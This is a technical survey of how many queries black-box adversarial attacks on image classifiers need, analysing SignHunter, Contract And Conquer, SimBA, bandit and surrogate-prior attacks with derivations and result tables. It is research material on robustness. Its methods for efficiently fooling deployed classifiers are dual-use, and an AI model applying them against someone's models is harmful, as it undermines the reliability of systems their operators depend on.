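With an adversary that has a guaranteed number of queries, robust learning reduces to ordinary learning on a larger training set. The number of examples that ordinary learning needs depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. If the class also allows a certain kind of data compression, robust learning needs on the order of t log² t training examples, where t is the VC dimension divided by τ² and τ is the allowed error. Without such an adversary, the best general bound can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

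Conversely, if robustly learning a compressible class takes many more examples than this, no such adversary exists for it, and some adversarial examples must be hard to find using only labels. This does not protect a model in practice, because an attack can miss a few adversarial examples and still be very damaging.

### SignHunter and the one-step white-box attack

For a neural network, d + 1 queries near an image recover only the gradient at that image. The one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each gradient entry. SignHunter, a score-based attack introduced by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, searches for these signs directly.

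There are 2^d possible sign vectors v. Let g be the gradient of the loss, which the attacker now wants to raise. If the loss is linear near x, moving to x + εv raises it by

ε · Σ vᵢgᵢ.

Each sign affects only its own term of the sum, so the attacker can determine it without knowing the others. SignHunter starts with an arbitrary sign vector, flips all the signs, and keeps the change if the loss rises. It then tries flipping the first half, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single signs.

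Suppose an input has four values and the gradient is (3, 3, −2, −3). The attack starts with all plus signs, which give a sum of 1. Flipping every sign gives −1, so the attack undoes the change. Flipping the first two signs gives −11, so it undoes that too. Flipping the last two gives 11, the maximum, after four queries. Flipping each sign individually takes four more queries and confirms the result.

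When d is a power of two, the whole search takes 2d queries. The theorem's general count is 2,048 for MNIST, 8,192 for CIFAR-10 and 524,288 for ImageNet. After that many queries, every sign is correct and the perturbation is the same one FGSM computes from the gradient. SignHunter stops as soon as a query causes a misclassification, so it can succeed on images where FGSM fails. In one CIFAR-10 test with an ℓ2 budget, FGSM failed on 32% of the images and SignHunter on 21%.

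Flipping the signs one at a time would take only d + 1 queries. SignHunter starts with large blocks because they can raise the loss sooner, but the guarantee provides little information about this early phase. If the gradient entries all have the same size and the starting signs are unrelated to the true ones, a pass over k blocks raises the loss by about √(2k/(πd)) times as much as FGSM. On ImageNet, that is 4.7% of FGSM's increase after 1,024 queries. Progress follows the same square-root law as a gradient estimate from random directions. The common cap of 10,000 queries is far below the number in the theorem, so the theorem does not explain why the attack often succeeds on ImageNet well within that cap.

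The theorem assumes that a finite difference of losses closely approximates the slope in every sign direction. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly set the trial step to the full budget ε, so, apart from clipping to the pixel range, every query in the first search lies at a corner of the allowed region. Flipping one sign then measures the slope near that corner instead of at x. If the gradient has length 1 and the loss is L-smooth with L = 1, the gradient can change by 0.05 per entry between x and a corner under an ImageNet budget of 0.05. A typical entry is only 0.0026, so the measured signs could be entirely different from those FGSM uses. A shorter trial step reduces this error, but the effect of flipping a single sign soon becomes too small to detect in the rounded scores.

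When the assumption fails, SignHunter still keeps only changes that raise the loss, so it is still a reasonable attack, but it has no guarantee. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is relative to FGSM, which is much weaker than PGD. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with ε = 8/255, SignHunter reduced accuracy to 47.16% with 5,000 queries, while PGD reduced it to 45.71% with 200 gradient steps.

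Finding the gradient's signs in far fewer than d queries would require more informative answers. Even if each answer gave the number of wrong signs, an attacker would need at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries, or 8,752 on ImageNet. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to infer that number from scores. In a test with 80 signs, an existing search algorithm found them all in about 21 queries when the gradient entries had equal sizes. When the entries had two different sizes, it used 51 queries and still got four signs wrong.

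### Contract And Conquer

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, offer a guarantee that does not require the target model to be linear or convex. The method trains a small substitute network separately for each image it attacks:

1. Query the target on the image x and on 299 similar images, and train the substitute to reproduce the answers.
2. Run a white-box attack on the substitute, and query the target with the resulting adversarial example.
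3. If the target does not make the same error, add the example and the target's answer to the training data.
4. Shrink the search region to points near the latest example, and start again with a newly trained substitute.

The search radius in each round is at most t times the distance between the last two examples, where t is slightly below 1 (0.99 in the experiments). After k rounds, successive examples are at most t^(k−1) · ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm.

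The proof assumes that each substitute gives every training point the same label as the target, with a gap of more than 2c between its highest and second-highest scores. It also assumes that no substitute score changes by more than G per unit of ℓ∞ distance, and that the white-box attack on the substitute succeeds in every round. Once t^(k−1) · ε falls below c/G, two successive examples are so close that the substitute must give them the same label. The newer one fools the substitute, so this label is wrong. The substitute matches the target on the older one, so the target must have misclassified the older example already. The attack therefore succeeds within about

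1 + ln(εG/c) / ln(1/t)

rounds.

For ε = 0.125, c = 0.1, G = 10 and t = 0.99, this is about 252 rounds. The ImageNet experiments allowed 500 queries per image and used 300 of them for the initial training set, so the remaining 200 were too few for that many rounds.

The assumption that the white-box attack always succeeds is the doubtful one. As the region shrinks around points that the target classifies correctly, a substitute that fits those points has less and less room for an adversarial example. If the target has no adversarial example within ε of x, the lemma implies that the assumptions cannot all hold for that many rounds. An attacker can check the assumptions while the method runs but cannot know beforehand that they will hold, so the lemma does not guarantee success against a given model.

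Chistyakova and Pautov report a 100% success rate within 300 to 500 queries on 100 images per setting, but the perturbations were large. With score access to an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance was 0.122, about four times the common budget of 8/255. With labels only, it was 0.153, which exceeds the stated search radius of 0.125. The tested attack may therefore differ from the one in the lemma, or the two numbers may use different pixel scales.

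## How a generous perturbation budget reduces the queries needed

Reproducing 100 steps of PGD on ImageNet would take about 30 million queries, but practical attacks need hundreds or a few thousand. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) report in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that the score-based attack SimBA succeeds over 98.6% of the time while perturbing as few as 1,665 of an ImageNet image's roughly 150,000 coordinates, chosen at random.

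The two numbers come from a 2019 test on 1,000 images and a ResNet-50. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* reports 1,665 as the average number of queries, not of coordinates. SimBA picks a random untried coordinate and adds 0.2 to it. If the probability of the correct class does not fall, it tries subtracting 0.2, and if that also fails it leaves the coordinate unchanged. Each coordinate takes one or two queries, so 1,665 queries test between about 830 and 1,665 coordinates. Keeping n of these changes gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.2√n, so the average length of 3.98 corresponds to roughly 400 changes. The attack therefore tested about 1% of the coordinates and changed about 0.3%.

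The SimBA paper explains this informally. If the decision boundary is close, an attacker doesn't have to choose a direction carefully.

### The shortest perturbation inside a random subspace

Suppose the margin is linear around the image x, with gradient g. The shortest perturbation that brings the margin to zero points straight against g and has ℓ2 length

ρ = m(x)/‖g‖.

If the attacker can only use perturbations in a k-dimensional subspace V, such as those that change only k chosen coordinates, then only the projection of g onto V affects the margin. The shortest successful perturbation therefore has length m(x) divided by the length of that projection.

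If V is random, it contains k/d of the squared length of g on average, because each of d perpendicular axes accounts for 1/d of it. The part of g in V therefore has a length of about √(k/d)‖g‖, and the shortest perturbation in V has a length of about

√(d/k) · ρ.

For k = 1,665 on ImageNet, that is 9.5 times the minimum. The factor varies by only about 2% for a uniformly random subspace of this size. It can vary more with random coordinates, because a few pixels may account for much of the gradient.

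The same square root made gradient estimates look hopeless earlier. With 1,665 directions, a step along the estimate gains only about a tenth as much as one along the gradient, but an attacker with budget to spare can take a step ten times as long. Setting the shortest perturbation in V equal to the budget ε gives the number of dimensions needed:

k ≈ d · (ρ/ε)².

If the margin is linear, the attacker can measure the slopes along k directions with k + 1 queries, and those slopes are enough to find the best perturbation in V. The table shows the resulting number of directions.

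| Minimum perturbation as a share of the budget, ρ/ε | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 8 | 376 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 31 | 1,505 |
| 0.25 | 49 | 192 | 9,408 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 768 | 37,632 |
| 1 | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |

The full factor of d returns only when the budget barely reaches the boundary. Doubling the budget divides the number of queries by four.

SimBA's results give a rough ceiling on ρ for an undefended ImageNet model. Its average perturbation of 3.98 lay in a subspace of at most about 1,665 dimensions, where the shortest successful perturbation is at least 9.5ρ, so ρ is at most about 0.42. That is about a twelfth of the ℓ2 budget of 5 used in Square Attack's ImageNet tests. The estimate mixes averages over images and assumes a linear margin. It also comes from the attack whose success it would explain, so it isn't independent evidence.

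Budgets in the ℓ∞ norm are even more generous on large images, because they allow an ℓ2 length of ε√d. Suppose the attacker starts from a random pattern of +ε and −ε and tries flipping the signs of k random blocks of pixels, at one query each, much as SignHunter does in its early phase. With a linear margin and large blocks, this lowers the margin by about ε‖g‖√(2k/π), so the attack succeeds at

k ≈ (π/2) · (ρ/ε)²,

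where ρ is still an ℓ2 distance and ε is the ℓ∞ budget. The dimension has dropped out. If larger images lie no farther from the boundary, they take no more queries. For ρ = 0.42 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 110 blocks, close to the average of 73 queries that Square Attack needed on a ResNet-50. Its median of 11 is much lower, so many images must be closer to the boundary than 0.42, or the attack's patterns must work better than random ones.

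### How well the square-root rule fits trained networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard derived the factor √(d/k) in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), three years before SimBA, and tested it. For each of 1,000 images per network, they looked for the smallest perturbation in the whole space and the smallest in a random subspace. They divided the ratio of the second size to the first by √(d/k), so a result of 1 means the rule is exact.

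| Network and data | k/d = 1/4 | k/d = 1/16 | k/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The last column is close to SimBA's case, where k/d is at most 1/90. On VGG-19, a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions required a perturbation 10.4 times the minimum, compared with a predicted 10. The ratio varied little between ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard deviation was 0.34 on MNIST, since 1% of 784 is only about eight dimensions.

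The rule can hold for a nonlinear classifier if its boundary is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness at each point on the boundary by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. Their theorem requires this radius to be at least about 5(d/k)ρ everywhere on the boundary between two nearby classes, where ρ is the distance to the boundary. For k = 1,665 on ImageNet, that is about 450ρ. If this condition is met, the shortest perturbation in the subspace is between 0.875 and 1.45 times the linear prediction, up to a correction that is small for large k. They could not compute the true curvature in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked almost flat except where those of different classes met.

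In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues measured success rates instead of distances, and for more than one norm. They ran 16-step PGD but let it change only k coordinates, chosen at random for each image. They attacked a small network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and, using 10,000 validation images, a ResNet50 on ImageNet. For each k they plotted the model's error rate against ε, so images the model misclassified without any attack count as successes.

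When Godfrey and colleagues multiplied ε by √(k/d) for ℓ2 budgets, or by k/d for ℓ∞ budgets, the curves for different k nearly coincided on all three datasets. An ℓ2 attack on 1% of the coordinates with a budget of 10 therefore succeeds about as often as an unrestricted attack with a budget of 1. At a fixed ε, success fell sharply only once k dropped below about 10% of d.

The exponents come from the linear model, where the gain from an ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to the gradient's length and the gain from an ℓ∞ perturbation is proportional to the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. A random set of k of the d coordinates has √(k/d) of the length and k/d of the sum. In general, for an ℓp budget with p > 1, the fraction is (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

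For ℓ1, the formula predicts that k doesn't matter, and this prediction partly fails. The best ℓ1 perturbation puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest gradient entry, so restricting the attack to k coordinates matters only if every large entry falls outside them. The extended version of *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) replaces the factor with a ratio of expected largest entries, assuming that the entries are normally distributed. This change improved the predictions for the smallest k but overcorrected for larger k. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attack success fell at the largest ℓ1 budgets, which suggests that PGD was working badly.

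| Norm | Factor on ε | Extra perturbation for 1,665 of 150,528 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | k/d | 90 times |
| ℓ2 | √(k/d) | 9.5 times |
| ℓ1 | No simple factor | About 1.3 times, from the rough estimate |

The factor of 90 applies to an ℓ∞ attacker who changes only a few pixels and leaves the rest of the budget unused. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, spreading the k choices over random blocks that cover the whole image brings the factor back to about 9.5. An efficient ℓ∞ attack should therefore change large parts of the image at once.

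Both studies searched the subspaces with gradients, so they show that adversarial examples exist there but don't measure how many queries are needed to find them. The estimate of k + 1 queries assumes that the margin is linear along each direction, which is only partly true. The SimBA paper plotted the effect of random pixel directions on one ImageNet picture, and the average probability fell almost in a straight line as the step grew. But for 27% of the directions, neither adding nor subtracting the step lowered the probability. If the probability were linear in the step, one of the two would always lower it, unless the slope was zero.

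### Fooling rates and viable subspaces

Dohmatob and colleagues used the random-subspace argument to bound the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool a classifier. They consider two classes and a score f that is positive for one of them. The fooling rate of a subspace V is the share of inputs with positive f that some perturbation in V, with ℓ2 length at most ε, moves across the decision boundary. It describes the best possible attack within V, regardless of how many queries that attack needs.

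Some subspaces are useless. If f is linear and V is perpendicular to its gradient, no perturbation in V changes the score. They therefore call V (α, δ)-viable if, for at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs, V contains at least a fraction α of the gradient's length. A random subspace is viable with

α = √(k/d) − t and δ = 2 exp(−t²d/2)

for any t between 0 and √(k/d). With k = 1,665 and t = 0.01 on ImageNet, α is 0.095 and δ is about 0.1%. An attacker in such a subspace almost never needs more than 10.5 times the minimum perturbation, if f is linear.

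The paper's main linear example uses inputs with d independent standard normal values and a boundary through the center. The distance from an input to the boundary is the absolute value of one standard normal variable, whatever the dimension, while the input's length is about √d. Suppose the attacker searches a subspace of k = √d dimensions and can use a perturbation of length ε = d^(1/4). The gradient's projection onto the subspace has about d^(−1/4) of the gradient's full length, so the attacker can cross any boundary within a distance of d^(−1/4) · d^(1/4) = 1. About 68% of the inputs are that close. At ImageNet's dimension of 150,528, the attacker uses 388 dimensions and a perturbation of length 19.7, about 5% of the input's length.

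The paper presents 68% as a lower bound, but that figure leaves out the correction t. With t = 0.01, the formula guarantees only about 58%, although the true rate is close to 68% for nearly every subspace. The example assumes that distances to the boundary stay of order 1 as inputs get longer. According to Dohmatob and colleagues, earlier work had measured this on trained networks and proved it for networks with random weights.

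For nonlinear classifiers, they replace the distance to the boundary with f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which would be the exact distance if f were linear. Suppose that f is L-smooth and that its gradient has length at least β on all but a share γ of the inputs. For any (α, δ)-viable subspace and any ε up to αβ/L, the average fooling rate is at least

P( f(X)/‖∇f(X)‖ ≤ αε/2 ) − δ − γ,

where P is the probability over inputs X with positive f. The proof applies the descent inequality from the analysis of gradient steps to the part of the gradient in V. Allowing for curvature costs a factor of two in ε.

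The limit on ε is restrictive. Lε can be at most αβ, so the gradient may change by no more than a fraction α of β over the whole perturbation. For a random subspace of 1,665 dimensions on ImageNet, α is about a tenth. Smaller subspaces require f to be closer to linear. Their second theorem removes the factor of two for functions whose gradient changes by at most θ within a given radius, but it requires θ/β to be less than α.

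Wide ReLU networks with random weights meet this second condition, as do two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where training barely changes the weights. But the results for random weights cover only subspaces whose α does not shrink as d grows, which excludes random subspaces of √d dimensions. In an earlier version of the paper, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) predicted that perturbations in such subspaces would fool networks at ε of about d^(1/4). In the published version, they keep this prediction only for the linear classifier and say that the theory doesn't yet extend to fully trained networks.

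The earlier version also contains a much stronger claim, that if a class region is bounded and evenly filled with data, one random perturbation about √d times shorter than a typical input causes almost every input in the region to be misclassified, without any queries. Trained classifiers don't behave this way. An MNIST image has a length of at most 28, so the predicted perturbation would have a length of about 1, but Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a length of about 8, and it caused errors on only 5% of images. Real images evidently don't fill a class region uniformly.

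### How close the bounds came, and better subspaces

Dohmatob and colleagues compared their bounds with the success of PGD inside random subspaces. They tested two-layer networks on simulated data with d = 784, a LeNet that separates the digits 0 and 8, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In every test the measured fooling rate was at least as high as the bound. They describe the rates and bounds as close in the main text, but write in the appendix that the bounds, although they explain why the attacks work, may be too conservative to predict fooling rates on networks.

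The plotted bounds also set θ to zero and the radius to infinity, which is exact only for a linear function. For these networks, the bounds are therefore linear predictions, not guaranteed minimums. The measured rates were higher than predicted, so curvature did not protect these networks.

A well-chosen subspace can be much better than a random one. Take the gradient direction at each of many inputs, and compute the covariance matrix of these directions. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the gradients' squared length lies along its eigenvector. If the k largest eigenvalues add up to s, the subspace of their eigenvectors is viable for any α below √s, with

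δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

To prove this, let Z be the fraction of a gradient's length that lies in the subspace. Z² averages s over the inputs and never exceeds 1. If Z is below α on a share p of the inputs, then s is at most pα² + (1 − p), so p is at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

For s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, δ is 13%. On the other 87% of inputs, the gradient's projection onto the subspace has at least half the gradient's length, so a linear attacker needs at most twice the minimum perturbation. A random subspace would need about d/4 dimensions to capture that much of the gradient, or 37,632 on ImageNet. The theorem sets no minimum for k and only requires the gradients to be aligned with each other.

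On MNIST, Dohmatob and colleagues computed the matrix from 1,000 gradients and found one eigenvalue far larger than the rest. When they added its eigenvector to separate test images, the fooling rate rose quickly with ε. Computing the matrix requires gradients, so a score-based attacker would need a substitute model or prior knowledge of where gradients usually lie, such as at low spatial frequencies.

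### Why adversarial training should raise the query count

Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images until few of them have an adversarial example within the training budget. In the linear model, this increases ρ/ε and therefore the number of queries. The attack needs about 1% of d random directions for an image at ρ = 0.1ε, but 25% of d if training moves the boundary to 0.5ε. In both cases, a white-box attacker gets the whole gradient in one backward pass.

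The gap between the two attackers at a fixed query cap should therefore widen. With Q queries, a score-based attacker who uses random directions can cross boundaries up to a distance of about ε√(Q/d), while a white-box attacker can reach a distance of ε. On ImageNet with 10,000 queries, √(Q/d) is 0.26. Consider two invented models:

- On an undefended model, distances spread evenly from 0 to 0.2ε. Both attackers fool every image.
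- On an adversarially trained model, distances spread evenly from 0 to 2ε. The white-box attacker fools 50% of the images and the score-based attacker 13%.

The same reasoning holds for an ℓ∞ budget. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed and ρ is also measured in ℓ∞, the random-block attack again needs about d(ρ/ε)² blocks.

The predicted gap depends on image size. On CIFAR-10, 3,073 queries are enough to measure the slope along every input dimension, so with 10,000 queries the linear model predicts no gap, even for an adversarially trained network. SignHunter came within 1.5 percentage points of PGD there with 5,000 queries, which roughly fits the prediction. Some gap should remain, because PGD computes a new gradient after every step, while a score-based attacker needs more queries each time they update their estimate. Curvature hardly matters when the decision boundary is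 close, but it can determine the outcome when the attack needs almost the whole perturbation budget.

The prediction also assumes that adversarial training changes only the distance to the boundary. If it also makes gradients more alike or concentrates them in fewer directions, a smaller effective dimension replaces d in the formula and offsets part of the increase. In the one direct comparison by Dohmatob and colleagues, adversarial training of a LeNet on MNIST lowered the fooling rates of random subspaces only slightly. That test covers one small network and lets PGD use gradients freely inside the subspace, so it's weak evidence about query counts on large images.

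## How regularities in a classifier's gradients reduce the queries needed

The bounds that grow with d assume the gradient could point in any direction. An attacker who knows roughly where image classifiers' gradients point can estimate them with fewer queries. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) argued that only such knowledge can greatly reduce the queries needed for gradient estimation, and measured two regularities that provide it.

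### The limit without prior knowledge

Ilyas and colleagues treat the attack as an estimation problem. With a few queries, the attacker must find a unit vector whose inner product with the gradient g is as large as possible. Finite differences along q directions give q linear equations for the entries of g, and the least-squares estimate is the shortest vector that satisfies all of them. It equals the projection of g onto the space these directions span, which is also the estimate that orthogonal directions give.

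If g is equally likely to point anywhere, no estimator can improve on this projection. The answers contain no information about the part of g outside the spanned space, so guessing that part makes the estimate longer without increasing its expected progress. The typical cosine similarity of √(q/d) that orthogonal directions reach is therefore the highest any estimator can achieve, even if the attacker chooses later directions based on earlier answers.

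The leading attack at the time used natural evolution strategies (NES), which average finite differences along random Gaussian directions without solving the equations. Ilyas and colleagues prove only a weak bound on the difference between this estimate and the projection. For 100 queries and d = 300,000, the bound allows their inner products with g to differ by 1.25‖g‖², although the projection's inner product with g never exceeds ‖g‖². Even so, solving the equations would change almost nothing, because a hundred random directions in 300,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular.

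### How many correct signs an attack needs

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker needs only the signs of the gradient's entries, because the best perturbation of a linear loss moves every value by the full ε, however small its entry gᵢ is. The size of gᵢ matters only when the attacker gets its sign wrong, which reduces the increase in loss by 2ε|gᵢ|.

Ilyas and colleagues tested how many gradient signs an attack needs to get right. They took one step of size 0.05 on each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, using the correct signs for a chosen share of the coordinates and random signs for the rest. With correct signs for a randomly selected 20%, the model misclassified more than 60% of the images. About half of the random signs are also correct by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct. The misclassified images include those the model got wrong before the attack, which for a typical ImageNet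 model of the time, such as Inception v3, are more than a fifth of all images.

So few signs are enough because, in the linear model, the random signs cancel on average. The step therefore achieves 20% of the full gain, as much as a step with every sign correct and a budget of 0.01. The gain also depends on which signs are right. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the largest 20% by magnitude account for 44% of the possible gain.

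Measuring 20% of the signs one at a time would take about 53,600 queries on Inception v3, whose 299 by 299 inputs have d = 268,203. Random directions reach the same gain with about 10,700 queries, or 4% of d, because their sign errors fall mostly on small gradient entries. This is still slightly above the usual cap of 10,000 queries.

### Neighbouring pixels have similar gradients

Nearby pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, and Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradient entries of nearby pixels are similar too. They divided the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images into square tiles and replaced each entry with the average of its tile. The cosine similarity between the averaged and original gradients stayed relatively high even for large tiles. Averaging removes fine detail and keeps slow changes across the image, its low spatial frequencies, so much of the gradient must lie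 at low frequencies. SimBA-DCT uses this regularity by changing one low-frequency wave pattern at a time instead of one pixel.

With tiles six pixels wide, an attacker on Inception v3 has to estimate 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 numbers instead of 268,203. If A is the cosine similarity between the gradient and its tiled version, an estimate from q random tiled patterns typically has a cosine similarity of A√(q/7,500) with the gradient, compared with √(q/268,203) for q unrestricted random directions. Tiling therefore saves queries if A exceeds about 1/6. If A were 0.5, the attacker would need about one-ninth as many directions to reach the same cosine similarity, but could not exceed 0.5 with any number of queries.

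Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, measure the saving most cleanly because they changed only the directions in the attack. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 50 random directions per step and a large ℓ2 budget, about 16 for Inception v3. The table shows mean queries per success, with success rates in brackets. It includes results for a surrogate gradient, the gradient of another model on the same image.

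| Directions | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,309 (97.7%) | 749 (99.8%) | 673 (99.6%) |
| Random, tiled | 910 (99.1%) | 372 (100.0%) | 429 (99.7%) |
| Random, biased towards a surrogate gradient | 745 (98.1%) | 331 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) |
| Tiled and biased | 649 (99.1%) | 250 (99.8%) | 232 (99.6%) |

Tiling alone cut the number of queries by 30% to 50%. This is much less than one might expect from the reduction in dimension, partly because each step uses at least 50 queries and these attacks take few steps.

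The regularity depends on image size. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) found no gain from working at a lower resolution on CIFAR-10, where the images are only 32 pixels wide. The stronger assumption that a few large entries dominate the gradient fails even on ImageNet, where Ilyas and colleagues found little such sparsity in pixels, wavelets or the principal components of the gradients. Signal-processing methods that recover sparse vectors from few measurements therefore offer no obvious way to save queries.

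### Gradients at successive steps

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the true gradients at consecutive steps of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The cosine similarity was typically about 0.9, so an attacker who estimates the gradient from scratch at each step ignores useful information from the previous step.

Their bandit attack keeps a running estimate v of the gradient and improves it with two queries per step:

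1. Draw a random vector u and form v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small number.
2. Move the image slightly along each of the two vectors, and query both results.
3. Shift v towards the vector that gave the higher loss, by an amount proportional to the difference.
4. Move the image along the new v, as PGD would move it along the gradient.

The next table compares it with NES on Inception v3, with a cap of 10,000 queries. The query counts cover the images that NES fooled.

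| Attack | Failures, ℓ∞ | Mean queries, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ2 | Mean queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandit with tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Using information from earlier steps saved 30% of the queries in ℓ∞ and 18% in ℓ2, though some of that saving may come from taking a step after every two queries. Using tiles saved more. But the same settings did not suit every model. With both attacks tuned on Inception v3, the tiled bandit attack failed on 17.2% of the images against VGG-16 with an ℓ2 budget, while NES failed on 11.6%.

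Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, worked out how much any such prior direction is worth. The attacker measures the slope along the prior and along q random directions perpendicular to it and each other, then projects the gradient onto the space they span. If D is the squared cosine of the angle between the prior and the gradient, the estimate's squared cosine averages

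D + (1 − D) · q/(d − 1).

This is never below q/d, so a useless prior costs one extra query per step, or 2% when q = 50.

Suppose the prior is the previous estimate, and consecutive gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If the errors in the old estimate are unrelated to the change in the gradient, D is about 0.81 times the previous step's squared cosine. Over many steps, the squared cosine settles close to (q/d)/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3 · q/d. The attacker then measures 51 directions per step and gets the accuracy that 265 would give without the prior.

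Part of this gain only makes up for taking small steps, which is when consecutive gradients are most alike. For an L-smooth function, a step of size 1/L can make all the progress available along a direction, and the previous estimate may then be worthless. For a step of s/L, with s between 0 and 1, Cheng, Wu and Zhu guarantee only that D is at least (1 − s)² times the previous squared cosine. With s = 0.1 the estimate becomes 5.3 times as good by this measure, but the smaller step guarantees only 19% as much progress from an equally accurate estimate, so the two effects cancel. In the worst case, then, memory makes up for steps that are too small but does no better than well-chosen steps without it. Memory does save queries where the function is smoother than the global constant L suggests.

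The test used 500 MNIST images and attacks that had to produce a chosen wrong class. At the larger step size, the median was 777 queries without memory and 484 with it. Halving the step raised the median to 1,596 without memory but only to 572 with it. An attacker rarely knows L for someone else's model, so this tolerance for a badly chosen step size is also useful.

### Gradients of different models

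An attacker can train or download a surrogate model and compute its gradient on the image without querying the target model. This gradient can help even if it is only slightly similar to the target model's, since unrelated directions at ImageNet's dimension typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.0026. If the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.1, then D = 0.01, and the formula above gives a squared cosine of 0.0103 with 50 random directions. Reaching the same squared cosine without the surrogate would take about 1,555 random directions.

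The surrogate in the first table was a ResNet-152. For each query direction, Cheng, Dong and colleagues added √λ times the surrogate's normalized gradient to √(1 − λ) times a random perpendicular unit vector. The best weight λ rises with the cosine similarity α between the two models' gradients and falls as q grows. With q = 50 on ImageNet, λ reaches 1 at α = 0.026, and the attacker should then follow the surrogate's gradient without estimating the target's. The attacker doesn't know α, but can estimate it by dividing the target's slope along the surrogate's gradient by the length of the target's gradient. The slope takes one finite difference, and the length is estimated from ten random directions. The length changes slowly, so they measured it only every ten steps.

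Using the right weight cut the mean number of queries by 43% on Inception v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. Adding tiles saved less than it would have if the two savings were independent, perhaps because the surrogate's gradient already has much of the low-frequency structure.

A poorly chosen weight λ can make the attack need more queries than it would without a surrogate. With tiled directions and λ fixed at 0.5, the attack on VGG-16 needed 634 queries on average, compared with 372 without the surrogate. The cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's was highest at the start of an attack and declined as the attack changed the image, so a weight that suits the first step is too large for later ones.

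Yan, Guo and Zhang went further and searched only along gradients of surrogates, which they call reference models. At each step, their attack replaces the random vector u in the bandit attack with the gradient of a randomly chosen reference model. There are only a few reference models, so the search can get stuck when none of their gradients aligns with the target's. To vary the directions, the attack applies dropout, which randomly switches off some of a reference model's units before computing the gradient.

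The main CIFAR-10 target was a wide residual network, attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The reference models were an AlexNet and four VGG networks. The last row of the table is a best case for the attacker, because the reference models and the target were trained on the same 50,000 images.

| Training images for reference models | Mean queries, no dropout | Failures, no dropout | Mean queries, dropout up to 50% | Failures, dropout up to 50% |
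|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 519 | 9.6% | 392 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 239 | 3.2% | 212 | 0.3% |
| 50,000 | 59 | 1.4% | 111 | 0.2% |

The bandit attack with random directions averaged 713 queries and failed on 1.2% of the images. Attacks using poor reference models without dropout therefore needed fewer queries but failed eight times as often. In the last row, dropout seems to double the number of queries, but if each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the average is about 131 with dropout and 198 without it.

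### Effective dimension

The regularities so far concern the direction of the gradient. Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, instead exploit the function's curvature. The Hessian of f is the matrix of its second derivatives, and each of its eigenvalues is the curvature along one eigenvector. Yue and colleagues define

ED₁ = the largest value, over all x, of Σ |λᵢ(x)|,

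where λ₁(x), …, λ_d(x) are the Hessian's eigenvalues at x. If f is L-smooth, no eigenvalue exceeds L in absolute value, so ED₁ is at most dL. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on private fine-tuning, use a closely related quantity that does not depend on the function's scale. They divide the sum of the eigenvalues of a matrix that bounds the Hessian by its largest eigenvalue, and call the result the effective rank.

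The earlier analysis of a noisy gradient step charged every part of the noise the maximum curvature L. But the noise spreads over all d directions, and it does little harm where f is nearly flat. Take a convex quadratic whose Hessian has eigenvalues that add up to T. For a step of size η with one Gaussian direction, the expected cost of curvature is at most

(η²/2)(T + 2L)‖g‖²,

instead of (η²/2)(d + 2)L‖g‖². The best step then guarantees an average decrease of ‖g‖²/(2(T + 2L)), so T/L has taken the place of d.

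The table applies this to four invented spectra with d = 150,528 and L = 1. The last column gives the number of queries needed to guarantee as much progress as one exact gradient step, using two queries per random direction.

| Eigenvalues | T/L | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 150,528 | 301,060 |
| Ten equal to 1, the rest 0.01 | 1,515 | 3,034 |
| Ten equal to 1, the rest 0.0001 | 25 | 54 |
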